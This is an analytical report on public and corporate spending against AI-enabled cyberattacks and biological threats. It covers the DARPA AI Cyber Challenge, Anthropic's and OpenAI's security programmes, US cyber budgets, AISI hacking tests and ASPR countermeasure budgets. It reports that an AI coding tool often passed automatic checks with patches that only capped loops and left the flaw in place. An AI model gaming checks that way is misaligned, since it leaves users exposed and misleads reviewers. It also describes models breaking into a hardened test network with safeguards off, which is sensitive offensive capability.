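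Reliability limited the teams more than money did. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final, and together they used 38 percent of the total. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, the New York security firm Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta built most of that lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

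The quality of automatic patches is a bigger worry, since a patch can stop the crash and leave the flaw in place. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, a crashing input for each planted flaw. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. When a flaw made a program loop forever, for example, the tool often limited the number of loops instead of correcting the logic. Among the finalists, the share of correct patches ranged from 23 percent to 100 percent. These tests used models from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but people still have to check the patches.

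### The follow-up and its unspent money

After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in software that critical infrastructure depends on. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

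On its own, the unspent money is weak evidence that funds were plentiful. DARPA capped each of the seven finalists' winnings at $200,000, so it would have paid out the full $1.4 million only if every team had reached the cap. One or two teams with other priorities would be enough to explain much of the unspent money.

Infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the challenge's systems. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not see how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Many run old or heavily customised machines on which they struggle to test patches and may be unable to install them. A larger prize for finding flaws would not remove these obstacles. The best results came where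 an institution took responsibility for the whole process, as in Trail of Bits' work with the US health department on medical devices, which has fixed many flaws through healthcare providers and their suppliers.

Cost remains a barrier for small projects. The finalists' systems are free to download, but in the competition they ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang and colleagues note that an individual developer needs a system that runs cheaply on one machine. Volunteers also need time. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped work for three weeks in the autumn of 2026 to rest. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in that field.

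The constraint in 2026 may well have been money for the people who check flaws, repair them and install the patches, and DARPA's prizes did not pay for them. The follow-up suggests that money for finding flaws was not the constraint.

### The AI companies' own programmes

By then the AI companies were finding flaws on a much larger scale. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026, and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them high severity. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, before any public release. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced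 about 150 more organisations.

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using the model, $2.5 million in donations to two open-source security groups, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, made up of credits rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

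OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and gives approved security professionals access to models that refuse fewer requests. On OpenAI's test of advanced security tasks, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests and the specialised version 95 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). OpenAI's engineers used the specialised model to find two serious flaws in the Chrome browser and three critical ones in a popular database. A successor for finding and patching flaws, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026). TechInformed reports that Amazon and Microsoft run similar tools internally.

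| Programme | Published sum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, main prizes | over $29M | Cash |
| AI Cyber Challenge, follow-up | $0.83M of $1.4M | Cash |
| Companies' model credits for the challenge's final | $1.05M | Credits |
| Project Glasswing, use of the model | up to $100M | Credits |
| Project Glasswing, open-source groups | $4M | Donations |
| Anthropic's open-source fund | $35M | Credits |
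| OpenAI's Daybreak | none | Model access |

The amounts in the table cannot be added up, because a credit presumably costs Anthropic less than its face value and "up to $100 million" is a ceiling. Still, the published credits are more than thirty times the published donations, although Anthropic describes human labour as the bottleneck. Anthropic also pays six outside firms an undisclosed sum to check what its models find.

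Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, according to the company's running count (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported. A system in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

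Critics think the results are even poorer. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The ledger reveals details only when a disclosure period ends, which probably explains most of the gap between 217 and 629. Both numbers leave out Glasswing's corporate partners. Outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

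VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic says that 94 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but it has also begun to offer projects a scanner whose findings they have to review themselves. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed most of them by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

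Paid staff seem to make a large difference. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. At about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. The comparison is rough because the two groups of flaws differ in severity, but it suggests that a dollar for maintainers' time would now do more than another dollar of model credits. The US government has tried to ease the same bottleneck with Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered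 the government's promises for the programme overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### How much of this counts against AI-enabled attacks

All of these programmes act on the threat of AI-enabled cyberattack, but the AI Cyber Challenge would probably have found funding even if nobody had worried about AI. DARPA held a similar contest for automatic hacking and repair, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, before large language models existed. ARPA-H says it committed $20 million because of the rise in ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock data and demand payment. DARPA's director did mention adversaries who use AI, but as one more reason to speed up patching.

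The challenge is therefore indirect effort. This does not lower its relevance weight, but it does mean governments are likely to keep paying for such work without help from AI safety donors. Project Glasswing is closer to direct effort. Anthropic says it wants to secure critical software "before increasingly capable AI models can be turned against it", though the company also sells security tools and gains from the publicity.

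Work that others would have done anyway should count for less. Maintainers found and patched one of DARPA's 18 real flaws at the same time as the competitors. In Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 of 7,349 entries (23 percent) are duplicates, which VulnCheck attributes to other people often finding a flaw while Anthropic's report waits. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them in time.

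The released tools could also help attackers. All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems, and the parts that find flaws and write crashing inputs are useful to criminals, who don't need software maintainers to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but judge that the benefits outweigh it, because the systems also repair the flaws they find and defenders can act before attackers do. This reasoning holds for a browser that updates itself overnight but is much less convincing for a hospital that cannot install the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before users have updated. Some of this spending could have a negative weight for operators that are slow to update.

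The harm from these tools is probably small by now. An input that crashes a program is not yet a working attack, and attackers with access to the newest models have something much stronger. OpenAI's latest models have beaten the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use their most capable security models, which lowers the risk of misuse but also excludes many defenders.

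The challenge's $29 million in prizes, spread over two years, is about $15 million a year. Even at full weight, that would add less than 3 percent to the $566 million that Manifund lists for 2025. Anthropic's credits could add more. If participants used all $135 million in 2026 and each dollar had a weight of one half, effective spending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would rise by about $68 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its causes that year. If unpatched flaws accumulate, the right weight is far below one half.

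## Government cyber-security budgets

DARPA's prizes came to about $15 million a year. US civilian agencies spent more than 800 times as much on cyber security in fiscal 2026, about $12.5 billion. The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, was $12.2 billion, more than twenty times what the philanthropists on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

### The US crosscut

Both totals come from a budget crosscut, a table of spending on one purpose across many agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes it online with the management chapter of *Analytical Perspectives*, a companion volume to the president's budget. OMB (2026) sorts cyber spending by agency in one table and by the NIST Framework, a standard list of security tasks such as detecting and recovering from attacks, in another.

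According to the Agriculture Department's budget papers, a 2017 law requires every department to itemise its cyber-security activities in its budget papers, using the Office of Management and Budget's definition. The crosscut therefore includes whatever fits that definition, from protecting a department's own computers to investigating hackers.

The request is $227 million, or 1.8 percent, below the 2026 estimate. But GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) shows that OMB often revises these figures by more than that. A year earlier, the White House requested $11.7 billion for 2026, about $800 million less than OMB now expects agencies to spend. OMB has also lowered its figure for 2025 by about $300 million. According to CSO Online's *The cyber winners and losers in Trump’s 2027 budget* (2026), cyber spending at the Securities and Exchange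 Commission and the Federal Communications Commission falls to zero. Both will still have networks to protect, so the zeros may reflect a gap in reporting.

The table leaves out the Defense Department. Its fiscal 2026 request for all information technology was $66.1 billion, according to the trade publication FedScoop, but only part of that is for security. Civilian agencies' cyber spending in the same year equalled about 18 percent of their $67.9 billion technology budget. If Defense spent the same share, its cyber-security spending would be about $12 billion, which would roughly double the federal total. That figure is only a guess, and most of the money presumably protects military networks.

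### Two figures for one cut

The largest share of the civilian money goes to the Department of Homeland Security. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. In April 2026, the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million, according to its budget summary, or by $386 million, according to CISA's request. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* reported that a third budget document implied a cut of $361 million.

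Congress had not yet passed Homeland Security's 2026 funding when OMB wrote the budget, so the summary's $707 million cut to CISA is measured from the yearly equivalent of the last continuing resolution. This stopgap law usually keeps spending near the previous year's level. CISA had about $2.87 billion in 2025, judging by figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Subtracting $707 million leaves about $2.16 billion, which fits the "slightly more than $2 billion" that CyberScoop found in the budget's appendix.

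If CISA's request comes to the same $2.16 billion, the $386 million cut must be measured from about $2.55 billion. That is close to the $2.6 billion that congressional negotiators had agreed on in January, so CISA was probably measuring from that agreement or from its own reduced operations.

| Starting point for 2026 | Amount | Cut needed to reach $2.16B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap level, used in the budget summary | about $2.87B | $707M |
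| Level implied by CISA's own request | about $2.55B | $386M |
| Level implied by the third document | about $2.52B | $361M |
| Level Congress later enacted | $2.6B | about $440M |

The last row is the most useful for judging what the proposal would change, because it starts from the money CISA actually received. But CISA also does work that has little to do with hacking. The posts the proposal would eliminate include 223 in a lapsed programme of chemical-plant inspections and 63 in bombing prevention and school safety, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and another 301 that were already vacant. In the crosscut, which counts only cyber security, Homeland Security's spending falls by $222 million.

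The White House asked for a cut of about $495 million to CISA's 2026 budget, and Congress approved a little over half of it. Lawmakers also added $20 million for hiring and directed CISA to keep the staff they were funding, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026). The bill did not become law until 30 April, after a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. The money did not restore CISA's capacity, because by then the agency had lost nearly 1,000 of the staff it had in January 2025, as MeriTalk reported.

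For 2027, House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), roughly $240 million more than the president requested. Democrats called the proposal a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 11 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its own funding bills on 16 November.

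The government is running on another stopgap funding bill, which the House passed by 370 votes to 48 and which lasts until 11 December (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). The law under which companies and the government share information about cyber-attacks expires on the same day unless Congress renews it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A lapse in that law would weaken defences without changing any figure in the crosscut.

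### Whom the money protects

OMB's two tables break down spending by agency and type of security task, but not by who benefits. The spending can be roughly sorted by each department's main job.

| Main use of the money | Departments | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal networks and help for infrastructure operators | Homeland Security | $3.05B | −$222M |
| Law enforcement | Justice | $1.27B | +$312M |
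| Own systems, plus support for an industry | Energy, Health, Treasury, Transportation | about $3.3B | −$103M |
| Mostly own systems | Veterans Affairs, State, Social Security | about $2.2B | −$18M |
| Standards and research | Commerce, National Science Foundation | about $0.6B | −$94M |
| Mostly own systems | All other civilian agencies | about $1.9B | about −$100M |

Helping infrastructure operators would do the most against an AI-enabled attack on society, because companies and local governments run much of the infrastructure such an attack would target. Law enforcement also protects people outside government. When police break up a ransomware gang, they protect everyone it would have attacked, but they have a much harder time reaching hackers who work for a foreign state. Research can help everyone, though it usually takes years.

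Protecting a department's own network mostly helps that department. The Treasury Department requests $59 million for its Cybersecurity Enhancement Account, which pays for the department's own defences and would not stop an attack on a bank or a water company. But a successful attack on the Social Security Administration could interrupt pensions, and one on Veterans Affairs could close hospitals, so society also depends on those agencies' networks.

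Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce and the National Science Foundation account for about $4.9 billion, or 40 percent of the request. The share that protects people outside government is probably lower, because Homeland Security spends heavily on federal networks and Justice has its own computers to defend. Including the industry support in the third row would raise that share, but the crosscut does not separate it from those departments' spending on themselves.

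The proposed changes inside CISA would move money away from outsiders. These are the larger ones for which Cybersecurity Dive gives a dollar figure and whose beneficiaries are fairly clear:

| Proposed change | Amount | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software to monitor federal networks | +$66M | Federal agencies |
| Security training for partners | −$45M | Infrastructure operators |
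| Regional operations, including 71 field advisers | −$42M | Local governments and utilities |
| Tests in which CISA's staff try to break into a system | −$19.3M | Infrastructure operators |
| Modelling of risks that spread between industries | −$18.5M | Infrastructure operators |

CISA would also cut funding by 75 percent for CyberSentry, which monitors the networks of participating infrastructure companies for intruders. The agency says better technology lets it run the programme for less. It would add 53 coordinators to work with the states, partly offsetting the loss of field advisers. Outside CISA, the National Science Foundation's cyber budget would fall by half, while the Justice Department's would grow by a third.

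Total civilian spending would therefore hardly change, but the help that matters most against an attack on society would shrink considerably. An analyst would miss this drop by applying one relevance weight to the whole $12.2 billion, rather than a low weight to spending on departments' own networks and a higher one to help for operators.

### How fast attackers improved in 2026

The White House published its 2027 budget request in April 2026. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

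The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no intentional way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
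| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI had released all three models in the test since July.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack. The network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one because no security staff were watching it, it was small, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, found less complete success. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

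Still, progress in AI hacking has been much faster than the budget cycle. AISI measures this progress by the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The 2027 budget has to last until September 2027, 17 months after the White House proposed it. At the rate estimated in February, the tasks that models can complete would become about twelve times longer over those 17 months, and newer models have already exceeded that trend.

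Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, expects openly downloadable models to gain comparable abilities during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Anyone, including criminals, can run such models without the developer's safeguards.

### Whether old budgets keep their value

Much of the evidence that ordinary security spending still works comes from the NCSC. In November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited known weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections between programs. The NCSC said best practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and the tools were noisy enough for defenders to spot.

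On this view, a budget that pays for patching, backups and secure logins hardly needs to mention AI. Attackers' goals have not changed much, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly make hostile groups faster and more efficient.

The NCSC has also given reasons not to rely on the basics. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet trust automated systems to act on their own. The models got into Zero Energy even though its designers had followed many best practices. After that result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days, and warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier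 was probably out of date.

The two views are compatible, since the attacks seen so far exploited neglected systems and Zero Energy was well maintained. The NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. Conventional spending would help these weaker networks most.

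More attacks do not by themselves reduce the relevance weight of conventional defence. If a programme lowers an attacker's chance of success from 10 percent to 5 percent, it prevents 50 break-ins in 1,000 attempts and 500 in 10,000. Labelled work against the same attackers would also prevent ten times as many, so the weight, which is the ratio between the two effects, stays the same.

The programme's weight falls if attackers learn to get past the old defences. If the programme now lowers their chance of success only from 10 percent to 9 percent, it prevents 100 break-ins out of 10,000 attempts instead of 500. Its weight then drops to a fifth of its earlier value, assuming labelled work remains as effective as before.

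The incidents recorded so far suggest that attacks are becoming more numerous, more than that standard defences are failing, which is a reason to leave the weight for 2026 roughly unchanged. Zero Energy is a reason to expect a lower weight for some of the spending once similar models are freely available. Defences that rely on slow human steps should lose the most value, because a utility that waits months for a security adviser's visit, or weeks for permission to install a patch, gives an automated attacker plenty of time.

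Spending on detecting and responding to intruders may become more valuable. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to alarms, and AISI did not test whether the models could have evaded a security team. Many real organisations also lack one. CyberSentry does some of this monitoring for infrastructure companies, so the proposed 75 percent cut looks badly timed unless the cheaper technology works as well as CISA expects.

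The same models could also let defenders do more with their budgets. CISA expects its $19.3 million cut to mean up to 240 fewer break-in tests, or about $80,000 per test. That would pay for more than 470 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost on Zero Energy. A real test also needs people to agree on its limits, prevent damage and explain the results, so the saving would be much smaller than this suggests. But if AI makes testing cheap, an agency could test far more utilities for the same money. The shortage would then be of staff to fix the flaws that the tests find, as happened with open-source software.

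Most of those repairs are paid for by organisations whose spending is not included in any government crosscut. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. A government adviser can tell a water company to replace a control system that no longer receives updates, but the company usually has to pay for the replacement.

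## Biosecurity and pandemic-preparedness budgets

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the US health department's agency for medical emergencies, develops, buys and stores medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and tests needed in an epidemic or an attack. In April 2026, the White House requested $3.34 billion for ASPR for fiscal 2027, about $355 million less than Congress had provided for 2026. In July, ASPR published a second budget, in which it and three other health agencies estimated that countermeasures alone would need $53.5 billion over the next three years. Flat funding would provide about $20 billion.

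### The request for 2027

ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* divides the request into these main lines:

| Budget line | 2027 request | Change from 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | $938M | none | Storing and replacing supplies |
| Project BioShield | $725M | −$125M | Finishing and buying products against listed threats |
| Advanced research and development | $654M | −$290M | Late-stage work on vaccines, drugs and tests |
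| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | $327M | +$325M | A reserve of drug ingredients |
| Pandemic influenza | $308M | none | Flu vaccines, drugs and tests |
| Management and operations | $290M | +$31M | Salaries and central costs |
| National Disaster Medical System | $65M | −$12M | Medical teams that travel to disasters |
| Health care readiness | $30M | −$277M | Specialist units for dangerous infections |

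The name of the budget line "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" is misleading, because the money would mostly pay for a reserve of the raw ingredients of essential medicines. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* presents this reserve as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. It would be useful in many emergencies but would do little against a pathogen that existing medicines can't treat. Without that line, the request is about $680 million (18 percent) below the 2026 level. Anyone sorting the budget by title would record a large increase in pandemic preparedness.

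Hospitals and drug development would lose the most. The White House wants to abolish the Hospital Preparedness Program, which distributes $240 million a year to help hospitals cope with sudden surges of patients. It would also eliminate the $10 million for "Disease X", a programme Congress created for outbreaks with pandemic potential, although ASPR would still fund some work on unknown pathogens from other budget lines.

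Congress may well ignore much of this. For 2026, the White House asked for $2.83 billion and Congress provided $3.69 billion, more than either the House or the Senate had first proposed. The 2027 amount is still undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release its health bill until November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

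### Why the July budget is so much larger

The law requires ASPR to update a five-year plan for countermeasures every year. A normal budget request must fit within the president's total for all spending, but the agencies prepare this plan "without regard to competing priorities", according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The table shows their estimates for 2027 to 2029. BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, is the part of ASPR that pays companies to develop countermeasures.

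| Agency | Judged need | Flat funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $33.2B | $5.3B | $27.9B |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $6.5B | $2.3B | $4.2B |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $10.8B | $10.5B | $0.3B |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | $2.3B | $1.2B | $1.1B |
| Food and Drug Administration | $0.7B | $0.7B | none |
| Total | $53.5B | $20.0B | $33.5B |

BARDA's part of the plan corresponds to three lines of the April request: advanced research, BioShield and pandemic influenza. With salaries, those lines total $1.79 billion for 2027. The July budget lists a need of $13.7 billion for the same work that year, almost eight times as much.

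The flat-funding column uses the White House's request for 2026 instead of the amount Congress provided, which was $675 million a year higher for BARDA and the stockpile together. Using the amount Congress provided would add about $2 billion over three years.

By contrast, the NIH figure for "flat" funding is too high. It assumes a cut of about 37 percent to existing research, in line with a White House proposal that Congress refused, then adds $1.7 billion a year for rapid-response research. The added amount is an estimate of need for a budget line that had no money in 2025. If NIH kept spending what it spent in 2025, its three-year total would be $1.9 billion lower. The two errors nearly cancel, so $20 billion is still a fair estimate of flat funding, but the gap at NIH is closer to $2.2 billion than to $0.3 billion.

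The agencies' estimates of need also depend partly on what they expect to get. ASPR lowered its estimates for four products against anthrax, smallpox and Ebola because the earlier figures were inconsistent with past funding and manufacturing capacity. Other estimates look hard to achieve. BARDA had 268 staff positions in 2026, and its share of the plan would require that staff to commit $13.7 billion in a single year.

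The $33.5 billion gap is the difference between the agencies' targets and their budgets, while the April request shows what the White House would pay for given its other priorities. Neither measures the value of an additional dollar. With logarithmic returns, that value depends on current spending and on what a doubling would achieve. BARDA would have to double its budget almost three times to reach the July figure. The plan suggests that BARDA has many projects left to fund, but it gives less guidance on which to fund first. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that responsibility is spread too widely across the agencies for the government to set clear priorities.

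### Stockpiles and listed agents

The July budget also sorts the five-year need, from 2025 to 2029, by threat:

| Purpose | Need | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any pathogen, or several kinds of threat | $22.5B | 34% |
| Pandemic influenza | $15.7B | 23% |
| Staff, logistics and other costs | $12.1B | 18% |
| Listed biological agents | $7.3B | 11% |
| Drug-resistant infections and other emerging diseases | $5.9B | 9% |
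| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | $3.6B | 5% |

The Department of Homeland Security lists 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, that it considers serious enough to need countermeasures. BARDA can spend BioShield money only on countermeasures for listed threats, so it could not use the money for a new pathogen until the department added that pathogen to the list.

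These products could help a great deal if an AI model guided someone through making a listed agent. More people would be able to attack, but the disease would be the same, and a smallpox vaccine works no matter who released the virus. Spending on smallpox and anthrax therefore deserves a fairly high relevance weight for this kind of attack.

The stockpile counts for much less against an unfamiliar pathogen. The licensed Ebola vaccines and treatments, for example, cover only the Zaire species. In July 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species, ASPR was still planning to start developing countermeasures against it as needed. If the stockpile can fail against natural relatives of a listed virus, it might also fail against a deliberately altered pathogen.

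A stockpile also costs money to maintain, because drugs and vaccines expire. ASPR estimates that in 2027 it will need $784 million to buy and replenish products that BioShield originally paid for. That is more than four-fifths of the stockpile's entire request, and nearly a third of it is for treating radiation and burn injuries. If the budget is otherwise flat, an extra dollar may therefore only keep existing protection from lapsing. ASPR warns that some products with no commercial market could disappear, wasting the money already spent on developing them.

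### Defences against any pathogen

The largest category in the July budget, at $22.5 billion, covers what ASPR calls threat-agnostic work, such as quickly adaptable vaccine technologies and drugs that act on many viruses. This work is arguably the most relevant to an engineered pathogen, but most of it is not yet funded. The unfunded rapid-response research at NIH accounts for $6.8 billion of the total. In 2025, NIH put about $590 million into threat-agnostic work, a fifth of its $2.85 billion for countermeasures.

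The rapid-response plan relies on prototype pathogens, which are representative members of each dangerous virus family. Researchers study them and develop vaccines and antibodies against them. If a related virus appears later, they adapt this work instead of starting from nothing. This should also help against an engineered virus, provided it still resembles its family.

An outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, shows how quickly a vaccine trial can start when the preparation is already done. Ethiopia confirmed its first three cases on 14 November 2025 and asked the United States for an experimental vaccine a week later. A trial began on 8 December, 24 days after confirmation, and vaccinated 527 people before ending for lack of new cases. The trial could start that quickly because BARDA had already paid for years of work on the vaccine. For a new pathogen, scientists would first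 have to design a vaccine.

Surveillance could give more time to respond to an outbreak. Most tests look for one known pathogen, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases, so it can detect organisms nobody was looking for. BARDA has started a project to bring such tests to regulatory approval, and CDC wants to track more pathogens in wastewater. Neither has published a separate cost for this work, but the amount is probably small, since all of CDC's activities in the July budget came to $410 million in the 2026 request.

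Much existing surveillance targets particular diseases. Between April 2024 and March 2026, CDC and local health departments monitored more than 23,300 people exposed to animals with bird flu, and tested more than 288,000 samples in routine flu surveillance. An unfamiliar virus could go unnoticed in such a system unless it made enough people ill to attract a doctor's attention.

Respirators and cleaner indoor air work against almost any airborne pathogen, natural or engineered, even before anyone has identified it. Neither has its own category in the July budget. CDC's work on respirators, which includes testing and approving them, is part of an $8.9 billion category for staff, logistics and general support. Air cleaning may be missing because the law limits the plan to medical countermeasures, and other agencies may pay for some of it. These budgets contain far less federal money for air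 cleaning than for flu vaccines.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders acts earlier, by making it harder to obtain a pathogen. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A list of recommendations on The Republic of Agora (2026), a site that republishes policy reports, would require every institution subject to US laws, regulations or funding to buy only from suppliers that screen.

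Neither of ASPR's budgets has a line for synthesis screening. Suppliers would bear most of the cost and might add it to their prices. A computer search checks the orders, so the main expense is probably the time of the experts who review suspicious ones. The government would have to write the rules, inspect suppliers and punish violations. If that took 50 officials at $200,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year, or 0.3 percent of ASPR's request for 2027. The real figure could be several times higher and still be small compared with spending on the stockpile.

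Spending is a poor measure of how much protection supplier screening provides. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a voluntary system that covers most of the market may still leave a gap. A legal requirement could close much of that gap for almost no public money, so the improvement would barely show up in a spending total. More money would help with inspections and better software, but it can't replace the requirement.

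AI could weaken the part of DNA synthesis screening that compares orders against known sequences, because a sufficiently new design may match nothing on the list. A stockpile of known vaccines has the same limitation. Checks on customers would still work, which is a good reason to fund both kinds of screening.

### How researchers separated biosecurity from health spending

Earlier researchers had no OMB crosscut for biosecurity like the one for cyber spending. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) reports that neither OMB nor Congress officially tracked these programmes as a whole at the time. For years, the best totals came from a small group of researchers who went through agency budgets, contacted officials and published the results in a series of articles, first called "Billions for Biodefense" and later "Federal Funding for Health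 Security".

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counted two kinds of programme. Biodefence-only programmes dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians, such as anthrax vaccine research and BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. Multipurpose programmes had at least one major element aimed at biodefence, along with other goals. The Hospital Preparedness Program was multipurpose because hospitals also need spare capacity after earthquakes and ordinary epidemics. The paper excluded money purely for pandemic flu, general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefence, and military programmes with no civilian use.

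The proposed budget for 2014 was $6.69 billion by this count, of which $835 million, or 12 percent, was solely for biodefence. The other 88 percent also had other purposes, so the estimate of biodefence spending depends almost entirely on how much of that part is counted. Counting 40 percent of it, as many aid donors do for partly relevant climate projects, gives a total of $3.2 billion. Counting 20 percent, which is closer to what donors find when they assess projects individually, gives $2.0 billion.

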